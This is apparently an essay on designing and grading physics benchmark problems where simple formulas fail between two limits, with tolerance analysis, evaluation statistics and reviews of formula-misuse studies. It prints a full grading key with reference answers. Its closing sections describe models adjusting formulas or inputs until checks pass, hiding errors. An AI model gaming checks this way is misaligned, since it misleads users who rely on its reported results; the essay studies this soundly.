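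The area check tests whether $F$ reproduces the known energy of thermal radiation in three dimensions. Gapless waves in three dimensions obey $\omega^2=c^2(k_x^2+k_y^2)+c^2k_z^2$. For each fixed $k_z$, they behave like the waves in this problem, with a gap of $c|k_z|$. Adding up the energies for all $k_z$ must therefore give the thermal radiation energy for one polarisation, so the area under $F$ must be $\pi^4/15=6.494$. The area under $B$ differs from this by only 1.4%, so a rough numerical check would not rule out $B$.

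At high temperature, $F$ contains the odd term $a^3/6$ even though the spectrum depends on $\Delta^2$, so requiring only even powers of $a$ is not a valid check. The odd term appears because the problem leaves out the zero-point energy. Adding $\hbar\omega/2$ for every wave up to a maximum wavenumber would cancel it.

None of the three formulas passes the next-term checks at both ends. A designer who wants one that does can use

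$$D=(a^2+2a+2)e^{-a}+(s-2)(1+2a)e^{-2a}.$$

In $D$, a solver has kept the correct cold-gas result and restored the missing 0.404 with a second exponential. The factor $1+2a$ removes the linear term. The quadratic term, $-0.808a^2$, is still wrong, and $D$ is up to 2.4% too low, with the largest error near $a=1.3$.

### Separations and the choice of tolerance

| $a$ | Reference answer $F$ | Error of $A$ | Error of $B$ | Error of $C$ |
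|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3993 | −9.0% | −1.4% | +0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.3634 | −21.8% | −3.0% | +0.8% |
| 0.6 | 2.2574 | −32.8% | −3.6% | +2.3% |
| 0.8 | 2.1610 | −36.7% | −3.4% | +3.3% |
| 1 | 2.0502 | −38.9% | −3.0% | +4.2% |
| 1.4 | 1.8031 | −40.3% | −2.0% | +5.7% |
| 2 | 1.4179 | −38.9% | −0.7% | +7.0% |
| 3 | 0.8624 | −34.2% | +0.5% | +7.5% |
| 5 | 0.2500 | −26.1% | +0.8% | +6.3% |
| 10 | 0.00554 | −16.1% | +0.3% | +3.6% |

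The error in $A$ is largest near $a=1.4$, in $B$ near 0.6 and in $C$ near 2.8. $B$ crosses the correct curve near $a=2.47$ and never rises more than 0.9% above it. The earlier rule for choosing a single point gives $a\approx0.84$, where $B$ and $C$ are about equally far from $F$. The rounder value 0.8 is nearly as good.

At $a=0.8$, a tolerance of 1% rejects all three. A tolerance of 5% rejects only $A$, and it accepts $B$ at every value of $a$. Published graders use both settings. *ABench-Physics* (2025) accepts a relative error of up to 1%. *PhysMent* (2026) allows 5% to accommodate rounding that accumulates over several tool calls. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also uses 5%, and reports that the exact setting matters little around that value. That may be true for its problems, but here the choice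 between 1% and 5% determines whether $B$ is marked correct.

Nusrat measured the effect of tolerance by applying 97 named mistakes to randomly drawn inputs. The grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers when a mistake's median effect was at least twice the tolerance, but at most 48% when the effect was smaller than the tolerance. It accepted every wrong answer from two of the mistakes, both of which omitted a correction factor in calibrating a radiation beam.

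Random inputs would cause a similar loss in this problem. With a 1% tolerance, a grader rejects $B$ only between $a\approx0.07$ and $a\approx1.84$. If a program drew $a$ between 0.1 and 10, evenly on a logarithmic scale, the grader would reject $B$ in 63% of the draws. One part of ABench-Physics reduces this risk by regenerating each problem with new numbers and giving credit only if the model solves every variant, but choosing the values of $a$ deliberately is more reliable.

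Nusrat's method for setting a tolerance also works here. It varies each decimal input by up to 0.05%, records how much the answer changes, adds the error from rounding the final answer, and rounds the total up to the next value on a short list. At the grading points below, a 0.05% change in $a$ shifts $F$ by less than 0.05%, and rounding to three significant figures adds at most 0.35%. The total is less than 0.4%, and the next value on the list is 0.5%, so a tolerance of 1% leaves a careful solver ample room.

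### Choosing the grading points

Checking only at $a=0.8$ would miss some mistakes not on the list. For example, $(a^2+2.2a+s)e^{-a}$ is only 0.1% too low there. It would also pass at $a=0.5$, where it is 0.9% too low, but not at $a=2$, where it is 3.1% too high.

The key therefore uses $a=0.5$, 0.8 and 2. The hot-gas constant is 4.6% too high at $a=0.5$ and the three-term cold formula is 4.6% too low at $a=2$, so each simple formula fails even at the test point nearest its own limit. With a 1% tolerance, no formula of the form $(a^2+pa+s)e^{-a}$ can pass at all three points, because $p$ must be between 2.20 and 2.35 to pass at $a=0.5$ but between 1.98 and 2.09 to pass at $a=2$.

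### The question

> Waves in a plane obey $\omega^2=\Delta^2+c^2k^2$, where $\omega$ is the angular frequency, $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength, and $\Delta$ and $c$ are positive constants. There is one mode for each wavevector, with no upper limit on $k$. The modes do not interact, their quanta are bosons with zero chemical potential, and the plane is very large. Let $u$ be the energy per unit area in equilibrium at temperature $T$, excluding the zero-point energy, and let $F=2\pi\hbar^2c^2u/(k_BT)^3$. Calculate $F$ for $\hbar\Delta/k_BT=0.5$, $0.8$ and $2$, each with a relative error below 1%. End with the three numbers in this order, separated by commas.

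Each condition fixes something that could change the answer. If the magnet's layers had two kinds of spin wave, both with this spectrum, the energy would double, so the question specifies one mode per wavevector. Zero chemical potential means the number of quanta can change with temperature. Without that phrase, a solver could hold the number fixed, as for a gas of atoms.

The problem states the exclusion of zero-point energy next to the definition of $u$ because solvers can overlook an exclusion. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, all four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts at an interference problem used a wavelength that the problem had explicitly excluded. In the same audit, the model returned a related quantity on a problem about vacuum diagrams. It correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 in every attempt, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors. A solver could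 make a similar mistake here by reporting the heat capacity, so the key lists those values too.

Instead of three numbers, a designer can ask for Python code that returns $F$ for any $a$. Zhu and colleagues allow submitted code to use only a few libraries, including SciPy, which can integrate numerically. A function that evaluates the integral this way is fully correct, since the question does not ask for a closed form.

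### The grading key

| Response | $a=0.5$ | $a=0.8$ | $a=2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 2.29865 | 2.16097 | 1.41795 | pass |
| Accepted range, 1% | 2.2757–2.3216 | 2.1394–2.1826 | 1.4038–1.4321 | |
| $A$, sum of limits times $e^{-a}$ | 1.6098 | 1.3678 | 0.8667 | fails at all three |
| $B$, cold formula with adjusted constant | 2.2163 | 2.0867 | 1.4080 | fails at 0.5 and 0.8 |
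| $C$, linear term cancelled by hand | 2.3389 | 2.2320 | 1.5174 | fails at all three |
| $D$, two exponentials | 2.2686 | 2.1173 | 1.3904 | fails at all three |
| Cold formula, unadjusted | 1.9712 | 1.9052 | 1.3534 | fails at all three |
| Heat capacity instead of energy | 7.0886 | 6.9007 | 5.5060 | fails at all three |

A response passes only if all three numbers lie in their ranges. With a 5% tolerance, $B$ and $D$ would pass at every point, and only the value at $a=2$ would reject $C$. Even with a 1% tolerance, $D$ differs from the correct values by only about twice the tolerance. A designer concerned about formulas like $D$ can halve both the requested error and the tolerance.

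This Python function computes the reference values:

```python
from math import expm1
from scipy.integrate import quad

def F(a):
    return quad(lambda x: x*x/expm1(x), a, a + 50)[0]
```

`expm1(x)` computes $e^x-1$ without losing digits when $x$ is small. The integral stops at $a+50$ because the rest is negligible and an infinite upper limit could make the exponential overflow.

Before using the key, the designer should test it with answers just inside and just outside the tolerance. Nusrat shifted 9,000 correct answers by 0.9 and 1.1 times the tolerance, and the grader accepted all of the first group and rejected all of the second. At $a=0.8$, these shifts give 2.1804, which the key must accept, and 2.1847, which it must reject. The key must also accept the rounded answers 2.30, 2.16 and 1.42. Nusrat also looked for the constant that would pass most often, and for one type of problem a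 constant passed 29% of the time. No constant can pass here because the three accepted ranges do not overlap.

The matched control keeps the question's wording and changes only the three values of $\hbar\Delta/k_BT$, to 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. The correct answer is 2.404 for all three. All four wrong formulas also pass, since the largest error is 0.4%, from $A$ at 0.004. $A$ and $B$ would fail a control at $a=0.1$, even though the hot-gas constant is accurate to 0.2% there. The cold end is unsuitable because its leading behaviour is still 18% too low at $a=10$ and 2% too low at $a=100$.

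## Measuring how often models fail in the crossover

The grading key for the gapped waves is used to check whether one response to one problem is right. Measuring a failure rate requires many problems, and interpreting it requires a comparison, because a model that fails 60% of crossover problems may also fail 60% of all physics problems.

### Two controls for each problem

Each crossover problem therefore has two matched controls, one in each limit. For the water waves under a rigid lid, suitable values of $q=kh$ are 0.4 for the crossover problem and 0.001 and 100 for the controls.

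The controls have to lie deep in the limits. At $q=5$ the thick-layer formula is accurate, but the interpolation $q/(1+3q)$ is still 6% too low. A solver who used the interpolation would fail a control there, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the solver did not know the limit. At $q=100$ the interpolation is only 0.3% too low, so the solver would pass. Some problems, such as the gapped waves, can have a control in only one limit.

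*Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. The experiment included a problem only if a familiar formula agreed with the correct answer to within 2% in the control version and differed from it by at least 15% in the other version. The grader's tolerance was 5%, so a model that always used the familiar formula would pass all the control versions and fail all the others.

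Before the first run, the experimenter should write down the grading points, the tolerance, the list of wrong formulas, the number of attempts, each model's settings, the treatment of unreadable responses and the main comparison. Otherwise it is too easy to look at the results and then choose the tolerance that makes them most striking. Ran and colleagues fixed their decision rules in advance and reported the outcome of each, including those that failed. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, also stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts and criteria, which would reveal a later change of even one character.

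### Tracing a wrong answer to a formula

A wrong response is more informative if the experimenter can tell which formula produced it. The table gives the values of several formulas for the wave problem at the three grading points.

| Formula | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.4$ | $q=1$ | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(2+\coth q)$ | 0.0831 | 0.2159 | 0.3018 | None |
| $q$ | 0.1000 | 0.4000 | 1.0000 | Thin-layer formula used everywhere |
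| $1/3$ | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | Thick-layer formula used everywhere |
| $\tfrac13\tanh 3q$ | 0.0971 | 0.2779 | 0.3317 | Textbook formula adjusted to the limits |
| $q/(1+3q)$ | 0.0769 | 0.1818 | 0.2500 | Limits joined through their reciprocals |
| $q/\sqrt{1+9q^2}$ | 0.0958 | 0.2561 | 0.3162 | Limits joined by a power with $n=-2$ |
| $1/(1+2\coth q)$ | 0.0475 | 0.1596 | 0.2758 | Lid replaced by an open surface |

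A solver who returns $q$ or $1/3$ has not noticed that the simple formulas fail here. One who returns an interpolation has noticed, but has guessed the value between the limits. The open-surface formula fails a control because it gives half the correct value in a thin layer. Values that match nothing on the list often come from calculation errors, but they can also come from an unanticipated formula. The experimenter can add such formulas to the list after the run if the report labels them as later additions.

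All three values should match, since a single one can match by accident. If wrong values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of ten, each has a 1.7% chance of falling within 2% of a given formula's prediction. With ten formulas on the list, up to 17% of unrelated errors would match one of them at a single point. If the three values are independent, fewer than one in 10,000 would match the same formula at all three points.

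### How many problems the experiment needs

Suppose a model fails 8 of 40 independent crossover problems, an error rate of 20%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/40}=0.063$, so the 95% interval extends about 12 percentage points either way. A more careful method for small samples gives 10% to 35%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 246 problems.

It is tempting to ask each problem many times instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why this helps only partly, by splitting the score on a question into a fixed part, which depends on the question, and a random part, which changes from one attempt to the next. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of failing problem $i$. For $n$ independent problems with $K$ attempts each, the squared standard error of the average error rate is

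$$\frac1n\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{K}\right],$$

where the bar means an average over problems. More attempts shrink only the second term. With 40 problems and an average error rate of 20%, the interval extends this many points either way:

| How the failures spread over problems | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem fails 20% of the time | 12.4 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
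| Half of the variance lies between problems | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Eight problems always fail, the rest never do | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Real models may be close to the last row. In Tufino and colleagues' relative-motion test, a model that failed a question nearly always gave the same wrong answer across 30 attempts. Counting 200 responses to 40 such problems as 200 independent results would give an interval of 5.5 points instead of the correct 12.4.

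Using related problems also makes the estimate less certain. Ten physical systems with four variants each make 40 problems, but if a model fails either all or none of each system's variants, the experiment has only ten independent results and the interval grows to 25 points either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard errors on two widely used tests. A few problems can also make up a large share of the errors of one type. *Physics* (2025), a university-level benchmark, analyzes 173 wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 35 that came from misreading a figure, 17 were answers to two circuit problems.

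Matching each crossover problem with a control makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model fails ten of 40 crossover problems and two of the 40 controls in one limit, and it also fails the crossover versions of those two. The difference is 20 points. The interval around it is 15 points either way if the two sets are treated as unrelated, but about 12 if each problem is compared with its own control. If a strong model answers all 40 problems correctly, and the problems are independent, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7%.

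### Average accuracy and success at least once

Two models can both average 80% accuracy over four attempts at 40 problems but fail in different ways. One solves the same 32 problems every time and always fails the other eight, which is a gap in what it can do. The other has an 80% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so it makes occasional mistakes but solves almost every problem at least once ($1-0.2^4=99.8\%$).

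Both figures are therefore worth reporting. On the repaired CritPt questions in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55% and solved 69% at least once in four attempts. With a 55% chance on every question, it would have solved about 96% at least once, so most of its failures must have been concentrated on particular questions.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds is a poor measure of reliability, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is right. It also counts answers that are correct by luck. Ran and colleagues had one small model write 64 short programs for each problem. When they reran the rare correct programs with new numbers, only about half still gave the correct result. Grading at three points makes lucky answers less likely, but with many attempts, any isolated success is still worth rerunning at new values.

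### The formula-misuse study

Ran and colleagues collected 72 physical mechanisms from the atmospheric and related environmental sciences. Each has a standard formula, a limit to that formula's validity, and a replacement for use beyond the limit. One author checked all three by hand against a textbook or research article, and another repeated the check independently. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide is proportional to the rise in concentration when the rise is small, but for larger rises it grows with the logarithm of the concentration. For a doubling from 280 parts per million, the linear rule gives 5.35 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the logarithmic one gives 3.71.

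The researchers wrote four versions of each problem. The *inside* version has values for which the standard formula holds. In the *outside* version, a single changed condition makes the formula fail. The other two add one sentence to the outside version. One states the correct formula, and the other warns that the standard treatment does not hold, without giving a replacement. With 20 sets of numbers per mechanism, this made 5,760 questions. Models answered by writing a program, which they could revise up to five times if it did not run.

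The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the open models lost between the inside and outside versions. In "thinking" mode, a model reasons at length before it answers. The two Ministral models ran only with this mode off.

| Model | Loss without thinking | Loss with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57 | 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |
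| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 | 22 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30 | 32 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40 | 35 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 46 | – |
| Ministral 3 14B | 44 | – |

The losses in these 16 configurations range from 13 to 57 points, and every 95% interval excludes zero. The figures cover 69 mechanisms, because the researchers later reworded the other three. Including those three raises every loss, by at most 4.7 points.

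A larger loss does not always mean a worse model. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's loss from 31 to 53 points. But on a separate set of textbook problems, thinking raised its accuracy both on the originals (27% to 54%) and on versions where the original method no longer worked (9% to 29%). The gap between the two widened because the model improved more on the easier originals. Reports of a loss should therefore include the two accuracies behind it.

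Many of the errors came from the standard formula. Depending on the configuration, between 32% and 69% of wrong outside answers lay within 2% of the value it gives. Stating the correct formula nearly closed the gap, leaving accuracy on the outside problems between 8 points below and 14 points above accuracy on the inside ones. However, only 6 of the 16 configurations met the stricter test the researchers had set in advance, which required the whole 95% interval for the gap to lie within 10 points of zero. The warning alone recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points.

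Models tended to fail on the same mechanisms, so running more models on the same problems is no substitute for writing more problems. Every open configuration failed on seven of these mechanisms, including how methane's warming effect grows with its concentration and how a falling raindrop evaporates.

The evidence is weaker outside the researchers' own templates. They also changed one condition in existing textbook problems, sometimes so that the original method failed and sometimes so that it still worked. The second kind of change is a useful extra control, because any change to a familiar problem may confuse a model. The rule they set in advance required a loss of at least 20 points on the templates and an excess loss of at least 15 points on the textbook problems, with both intervals excluding zero. Fifteen configurations met the template requirement, but only one met both. On a new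 set of 54 changed problems, the excess loss averaged 12.7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 21.3. The effect is probably real on ordinary textbook problems, but smaller than on the templates.

### Results for proprietary models

The study also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two proprietary OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The "changed problems" below are 46 textbook problems altered so that the original method fails.

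| Model | Original problems | Changed problems | Outside version of templates | Loss on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no thinking | 79% | 78% | 87% | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 72% | 71% | 79% | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no thinking | 70% | 57% | 67% | 27 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 93% | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking | 91% | 97% | not tested | not tested |

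GPT-5.5 with thinking on gave only two wrong answers in 138 attempts at the changed problems. Ran and colleagues did not run the larger models on the matched templates with thinking on, so the 13-to-57-point range is weak evidence of how such models perform in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 is also older than GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Sol, which other studies have tested. Strong models that reason before answering may already rarely misuse familiar formulas on textbook-style problems.

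### What training changed

Ran and colleagues then trained small models on these problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, mostly strengthened what the model could already do occasionally. Before training, Qwen3-8B had failed all 1,280 attempts at each of 14 mechanisms, and after training with rewards alone it still had not learned 13 of them. When the model was shown one to four worked examples before the reward training, it learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases, compared with none of 8 without examples. A repeat with another model gave a result in the same direction but did not meet the criterion set in advance.

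The models became more accurate, but on the mechanisms they learned through rewards alone, they became worse at telling inside problems from outside ones when asked whether the standard formula held. The share of Qwen3-8B's errors that matched the standard formula rose from 30% before training to 75% after, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the errors came from different mechanisms.

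### How these problems differ from shared-limit problems

In this study, the misused formula is valid in only one regime, so checking another regime can expose the mistake. One mechanism concerns the width of a line in a gas's spectrum. Collisions between molecules broaden the line in proportion to the pressure, and the molecules' motion broadens it at any pressure. The standard formula includes only collisions, so in one example it gives a width of 0.415 MHz instead of the correct 18.0 MHz. A solver can find the mistake by letting the pressure go to zero, because the formula then predicts a line with no width.

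A designer can turn this mechanism into a shared-limit problem by asking for the width when the two effects are equally strong. If each effect alone gives a width of 1, the correct combined width is 1.64. Adding the widths gives 2, which is 22% too high, and adding them in quadrature gives 1.41, which is 14% too low. Both formulas give the correct width when either effect dominates. They are natural mistakes because collision widths add to each other and motion widths combine in quadrature.

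TPBench recorded the older kind of mistake in early 2025. Chung and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini for a cubic approximation to an integral from $b$ to 1, accurate to 90% for every $b$ between 0 and 1. The models expanded the function in powers of $x$ around zero, which works well only for small $x$, and then used the result at $x=1$ to find a constant they needed. Chung and colleagues note that both models seemed to know that $b$ had to be small. In some attempts, o3-mini also asserted without proof that the integral from 0 to 1 is $\pi/2$. The correct value is 1.652, so $\pi/2$ is only 4.9% too low, closer than the 1.546 from the experts' cubic. A grader who checked only $b=0$ with a 5% tolerance would have accepted it. Both models have long been superseded, so the example is mainly of historical interest.

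A search of preprints found no published set made only of shared-limit problems, so the error rate of current models on them is unknown. The closest sets are HARDMath, by Fan and colleagues, and HARDMath2, by Roggeveen and colleagues, whose problems require limiting formulas. The error rate on shared-limit problems could be lower than the rate of formula misuse, since a question about the crossover may prompt a model to derive the answer. It could also be higher, because checking limits will catch a misused formula but not a plausible interpolation.

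### Right direction, wrong ratio

Zhang's experiment shows that a model can understand a situation qualitatively and still get the numbers wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of imaginary worlds with different physical laws. Each model had to infer the laws, restate them in usable form, predict new situations and review its own work. Every stage ran in a fresh session.

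In one of these, called Decay World, every measurable quantity of a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. A spring's swing that starts at 10 cm falls to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Across 15 trials, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong ratio. Most often, the models assumed that energy was the decaying quantity and worked back from it. For the spring, the energy would then fall by 1% per second and the swing by only about 0.5%, leaving a swing of 6.1 cm after 100 seconds.

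In a simpler world, where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, none of the 45 numerical predictions had the right direction but the wrong ratio. These errors appeared only when one rule had to cover springs, heat, spinning tops and orbits. Checking signs or trends would have caught none of the 23 errors, and it would also miss a wrong interpolation that rises and falls in the right places.

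The experiment is small, with five trials per model and world, and Zhang calls the results descriptive. The 60 predictions come from 15 trials, so they are not independent. Each stage also starts from the model's own earlier output, so a wrong prediction may follow correctly from a wrong rule. Only three of the 15 trials in Decay World passed both earlier stages, but all three failed the prediction stage, so inherited mistakes do not explain every failure. Asking the models to review their work helped little. Across all the worlds, 30 trials contained an error in one of the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model reported none.

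### Numbers that should not matter

Changing an irrelevant number in a question can affect a model. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of four physics questions that differ in one detail, such as the floor area of the room where an object moves. They used algebra software to confirm that the detail could not change the answer, then measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer in each version.

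They called a model sensitive to a set if this probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and any other. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 50% of the 140 sets in the main comparison and Llama-3.1-8B to 23%. In the floor-area example, Qwen gave the correct kinetic energy every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the area grew from 10 to 80 square metres. The largest effects occurred when an irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. In one question, for example, the correct torque is 6.928 newton metres and a separate machine has a torque of 6.9.

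The study tested small, old models and measured confidence rather than accuracy, so it is weak evidence about how often current models get physics wrong. It can still help in designing crossover tests. A matched control differs from the crossover problem by at least one number, which could itself cause part of any difference in the results. To estimate that part, the experimenter can add a version of the crossover problem with the same $q$ but a different irrelevant detail, such as the temperature of the laboratory. The question should also contain no number close to a listed wrong answer. For the waves at $q=0.4$, a tank 0.28 m wide would be a poor choice because $\tfrac13\tanh 3q$ is 0.278.

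### Knowledge, regime recognition and calculation

A wrong value in the crossover can have at least three causes. The solver may lack the correct formula and be unable to derive it, may not notice that the simple formula fails, or may have the right formula and miscalculate.

Calculation errors explain little of the gap that Ran and colleagues found. On 17 of the mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking turned off solved 23% of the outside problems unaided and 97% when the question stated the correct formula. With a handbook of 60 formulas that included the correct one, it solved 54%. The 31-point gain from the handbook shows that access to the formula matters. The remaining 43-point gap shows that the model often failed to pick the correct formula from the handbook or to apply it.

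Models also fail partly because they do not recognise the regime, but recognition alone was not enough. When asked, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the standard formula invalid for 32% of the outside problems and 6% of the inside ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Yet its wrong answers to outside problems matched the standard formula about equally often whether it had judged that formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%), so it often used a formula it had just rejected. Ran and colleagues caution that their results cannot show whether a model lacks the replacement formula or fails to retrieve it. Asking models to recall relevant formulas before solving raised accuracy by 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which suggests that retrieval is at least part of the difficulty, but the gain for Qwen3-8B was too small to distinguish from zero.

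Sorting errors by reading the responses gives less clear results, because the categories can hide a failure to recognize the regime. Among the 173 wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B in *Physics*, 23% showed a lack of knowledge, 16% were calculation errors and 11% relied on invented assumptions. In one answer from the last group, the model gave the correct formula for the change in frequency of light from a fast-moving source, then dropped the factor that matters at high speed, on the assumption that the question came from an earlier chapter of a textbook.

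For a crossover problem, added information can separate the causes more directly. The experimenter gives the model the wave problem at $q=0.4$ in four separate sessions:

| Information added to the question | What success only with this addition suggests |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Neither the thin-layer nor the thick-layer formula is accurate here | The model had not recognised the regime |
| The equations of motion and the conditions at the lid and the boundary | The model could not set up the problem |
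| The formula $1/(2+\coth q)$ | The model could not derive or recall the answer |

A model that fails even with the full formula is miscalculating or misreading the question. The warning about the limiting formulas is a hint, so it belongs only in this diagnostic version.

Success is harder to interpret than failure, because a model that always derives $1/(2+\coth q)$ will be right in the crossover and in both controls without identifying the regime. Ran and colleagues raise the same possibility about their trained models, which may have learned to choose between two formulas or may have adopted the more general one. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can ask the model, in a separate session, for the range of $q$ over which the thin-layer formula is accurate to 5%. The correct answer is $q$ below about 0.025.

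## What a passed cheap check says about a formula

A physicist who asks a model for a formula usually has no reference answer and must rely on cheap checks. The value of a pass depends on the share $e$ of the model's formulas that are wrong and on the false-pass rate $b$, the share of those wrong formulas that pass.

Take 1,000 formulas with $e=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, and assume that correct formulas always pass. All 800 correct formulas pass, and so do 120 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 920 that pass, 87% are correct. In general, the probability that a formula is correct, given that it passed, is

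$$P=\frac{1-e}{1-e+eb}.$$

| Error rate | $b=0.1$ | $b=0.6$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e=0.05$ | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| $e=0.2$ | 98% | 87% | 80% |
| $e=0.5$ | 91% | 63% | 50% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a formula is correct by $1/b$, where $b$ is the probability that a wrong formula passes. If $b=1$, every wrong formula passes, so a pass doesn't change the odds. If the probability that a formula is wrong before the check is $e=0.2$, the odds that it is correct start at 4 to 1. A pass raises them to 40 to 1 if $b=0.1$, but only to about 7 to 1 if $b=0.6$.

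The assumption that correct formulas always pass matters more for a failed check than for a passed one. Suppose a badly chosen numerical limit check rejects 5% of correct formulas. With $e=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, a formula that passes still has about an 86% chance of being correct. But out of 1,000 formulas, 40 correct ones now fail alongside 80 wrong ones, so a third of the rejected formulas are correct.

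Running several checks helps only if they catch different errors. If three checks each had $b=0.6$ and were independent, a wrong formula would pass all three 22% of the time, and a formula that passed would have a 95% chance of being correct. Limit checks are rarely independent, though. A formula that a solver built from its two limits will pass the checks at both ends for the same reason. If the same wrong formulas pass all three checks, the probability stays at 87%.

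Both numbers also depend on the model. On the field theory problems of Liu and colleagues, $e$ ranged from zero for the best model to 59% for the weakest. A better model can have a higher $b$, because the errors it stops making may be the ones that checks catch. Suppose that $e=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, so 20 formulas in 1,000 are wrong but pass. If a new model makes only those 20 errors, then $e$ falls to 0.02 and $b$ rises to 1. A formula that passes is still 98% likely to be correct, but the check no longer raises that probability.

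### Estimating the rate for ordinary work

Shared-limit problems cannot be used to estimate $b$ for ordinary work, because the designer chose wrong answers that pass the limit checks and quantities with a wide crossover, which many everyday calculations lack. The problems do show that limit checks can miss wrong answers and, once models have answered the questions, whether models make the errors these checks miss.

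Existing collections of errors are biased too. Errors that people found because a check failed will make $b$ look close to 0. Errors from published articles have already passed whatever checks the authors ran, so they will make $b$ look close to 1.

An unbiased estimate of $b$ requires formulas drawn at random from a model's ordinary work, before anyone has checked or corrected them. The experimenter fixes the list of checks in advance, then determines which formulas are correct by a method independent of those checks. If $b$ is about 0.6, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 wrong formulas. Finding that many means sampling about 460 formulas if the model errs 20% of the time, or about 1,840 if it errs 5% of the time.

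Checking every formula by hand takes a lot of work, but $b$, the share of wrong formulas that pass, can be estimated by examining a random sample of the passing ones. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 formulas fail a reliable check and 880 pass. An expert examines 100 of the 880 and finds nine wrong. About 79 of the passing formulas are then wrong, so $b$ is roughly $79/199=0.40$, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.55. The sample also gives a direct estimate that 91% of the passing formulas are correct. For a model with a different error rate, $b$ can still help predict how likely a passing formula is to be correct, provided that the model makes similar kinds of errors.

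The closest published measurement comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*. They had a small model write its solutions in a form that software could run, then applied an average of about seven tests to each. The tests covered physical laws such as energy conservation, agreement between the steps and the final answer, and how the answer responded to changed inputs. The checker fully rejected 4.9% of correct solutions that ran, and had a false-positive rate of 15.8%. The errors it missed were most often wrong final simplifications. If we take 15.8% as $b$, a passing solution would be 96% likely to be correct at $e=0.2$, and 86% at $e=0.5$. A few limit checks would probably let more errors through, because they are less varied than these tests.

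There is also some evidence that naturally occurring errors often pass a units check. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, inspected 30 olympiad problems that a model solved only after further training. Before that training, one of the model's three recurring faults was a shortcut that gave a wrong answer with the right dimensions.

### Revising until the checks pass

A model that can run the checks itself may revise a formula until it passes. In the example with $e=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, 80 of the 1,000 formulas are wrong and fail. Suppose the model derives each of these again from scratch, with the same chances as before, until a version passes. About 70 become correct and 10 become wrong formulas that pass, which brings the number of correct formulas to 870. If the model instead adjusts each failing formula just enough to give the right limit, all 80 remain wrong, and only 800 of the 1,000 formulas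 are correct.

In both cases every remaining wrong formula passes, so $b$ has risen to 1. Anyone who runs the same checks again learns nothing, and cannot tell from the formulas alone which kind of revision took place.

Formula $B$ for the gapped waves is a cosmetic repair of this kind. It is the cold-gas result with an adjusted constant. The adjustment reduces the error at $a=0.8$ from 12% to 3.4%, but a limit check can no longer detect that the formula is wrong.

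Models do make repairs like this. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a ball rolls along a horizontal rail and then down a curved one into an electric field. The model gave the two ends of the horizontal rail different heights and got a negative value for the square of the speed. It then set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction but left the heights uncorrected.

Training on the checks could have a similar effect, because a correct formula and a wrong one that passes earn the same reward. In the simplest model of training, each kind of response becomes more or less common according to how its reward compares with the average. Failing formulas disappear, while the ratio of correct formulas to wrong ones that pass stays the same. Suppose that on a hard crossover problem a model starts with 5% correct derivations, 45% interpolations with the right limits and 50% formulas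 that fail. It would end with 10% correct derivations and 90% interpolations. The final share of correct derivations could be lower if interpolations are easier to produce reliably, or higher if the checks lead the model to reason more carefully.

### What training experiments have found

This argument is mainly theoretical. No one appears to have published a measurement of $b$ for limit checks before and after such training, and two experiments with related checks suggest different conclusions.

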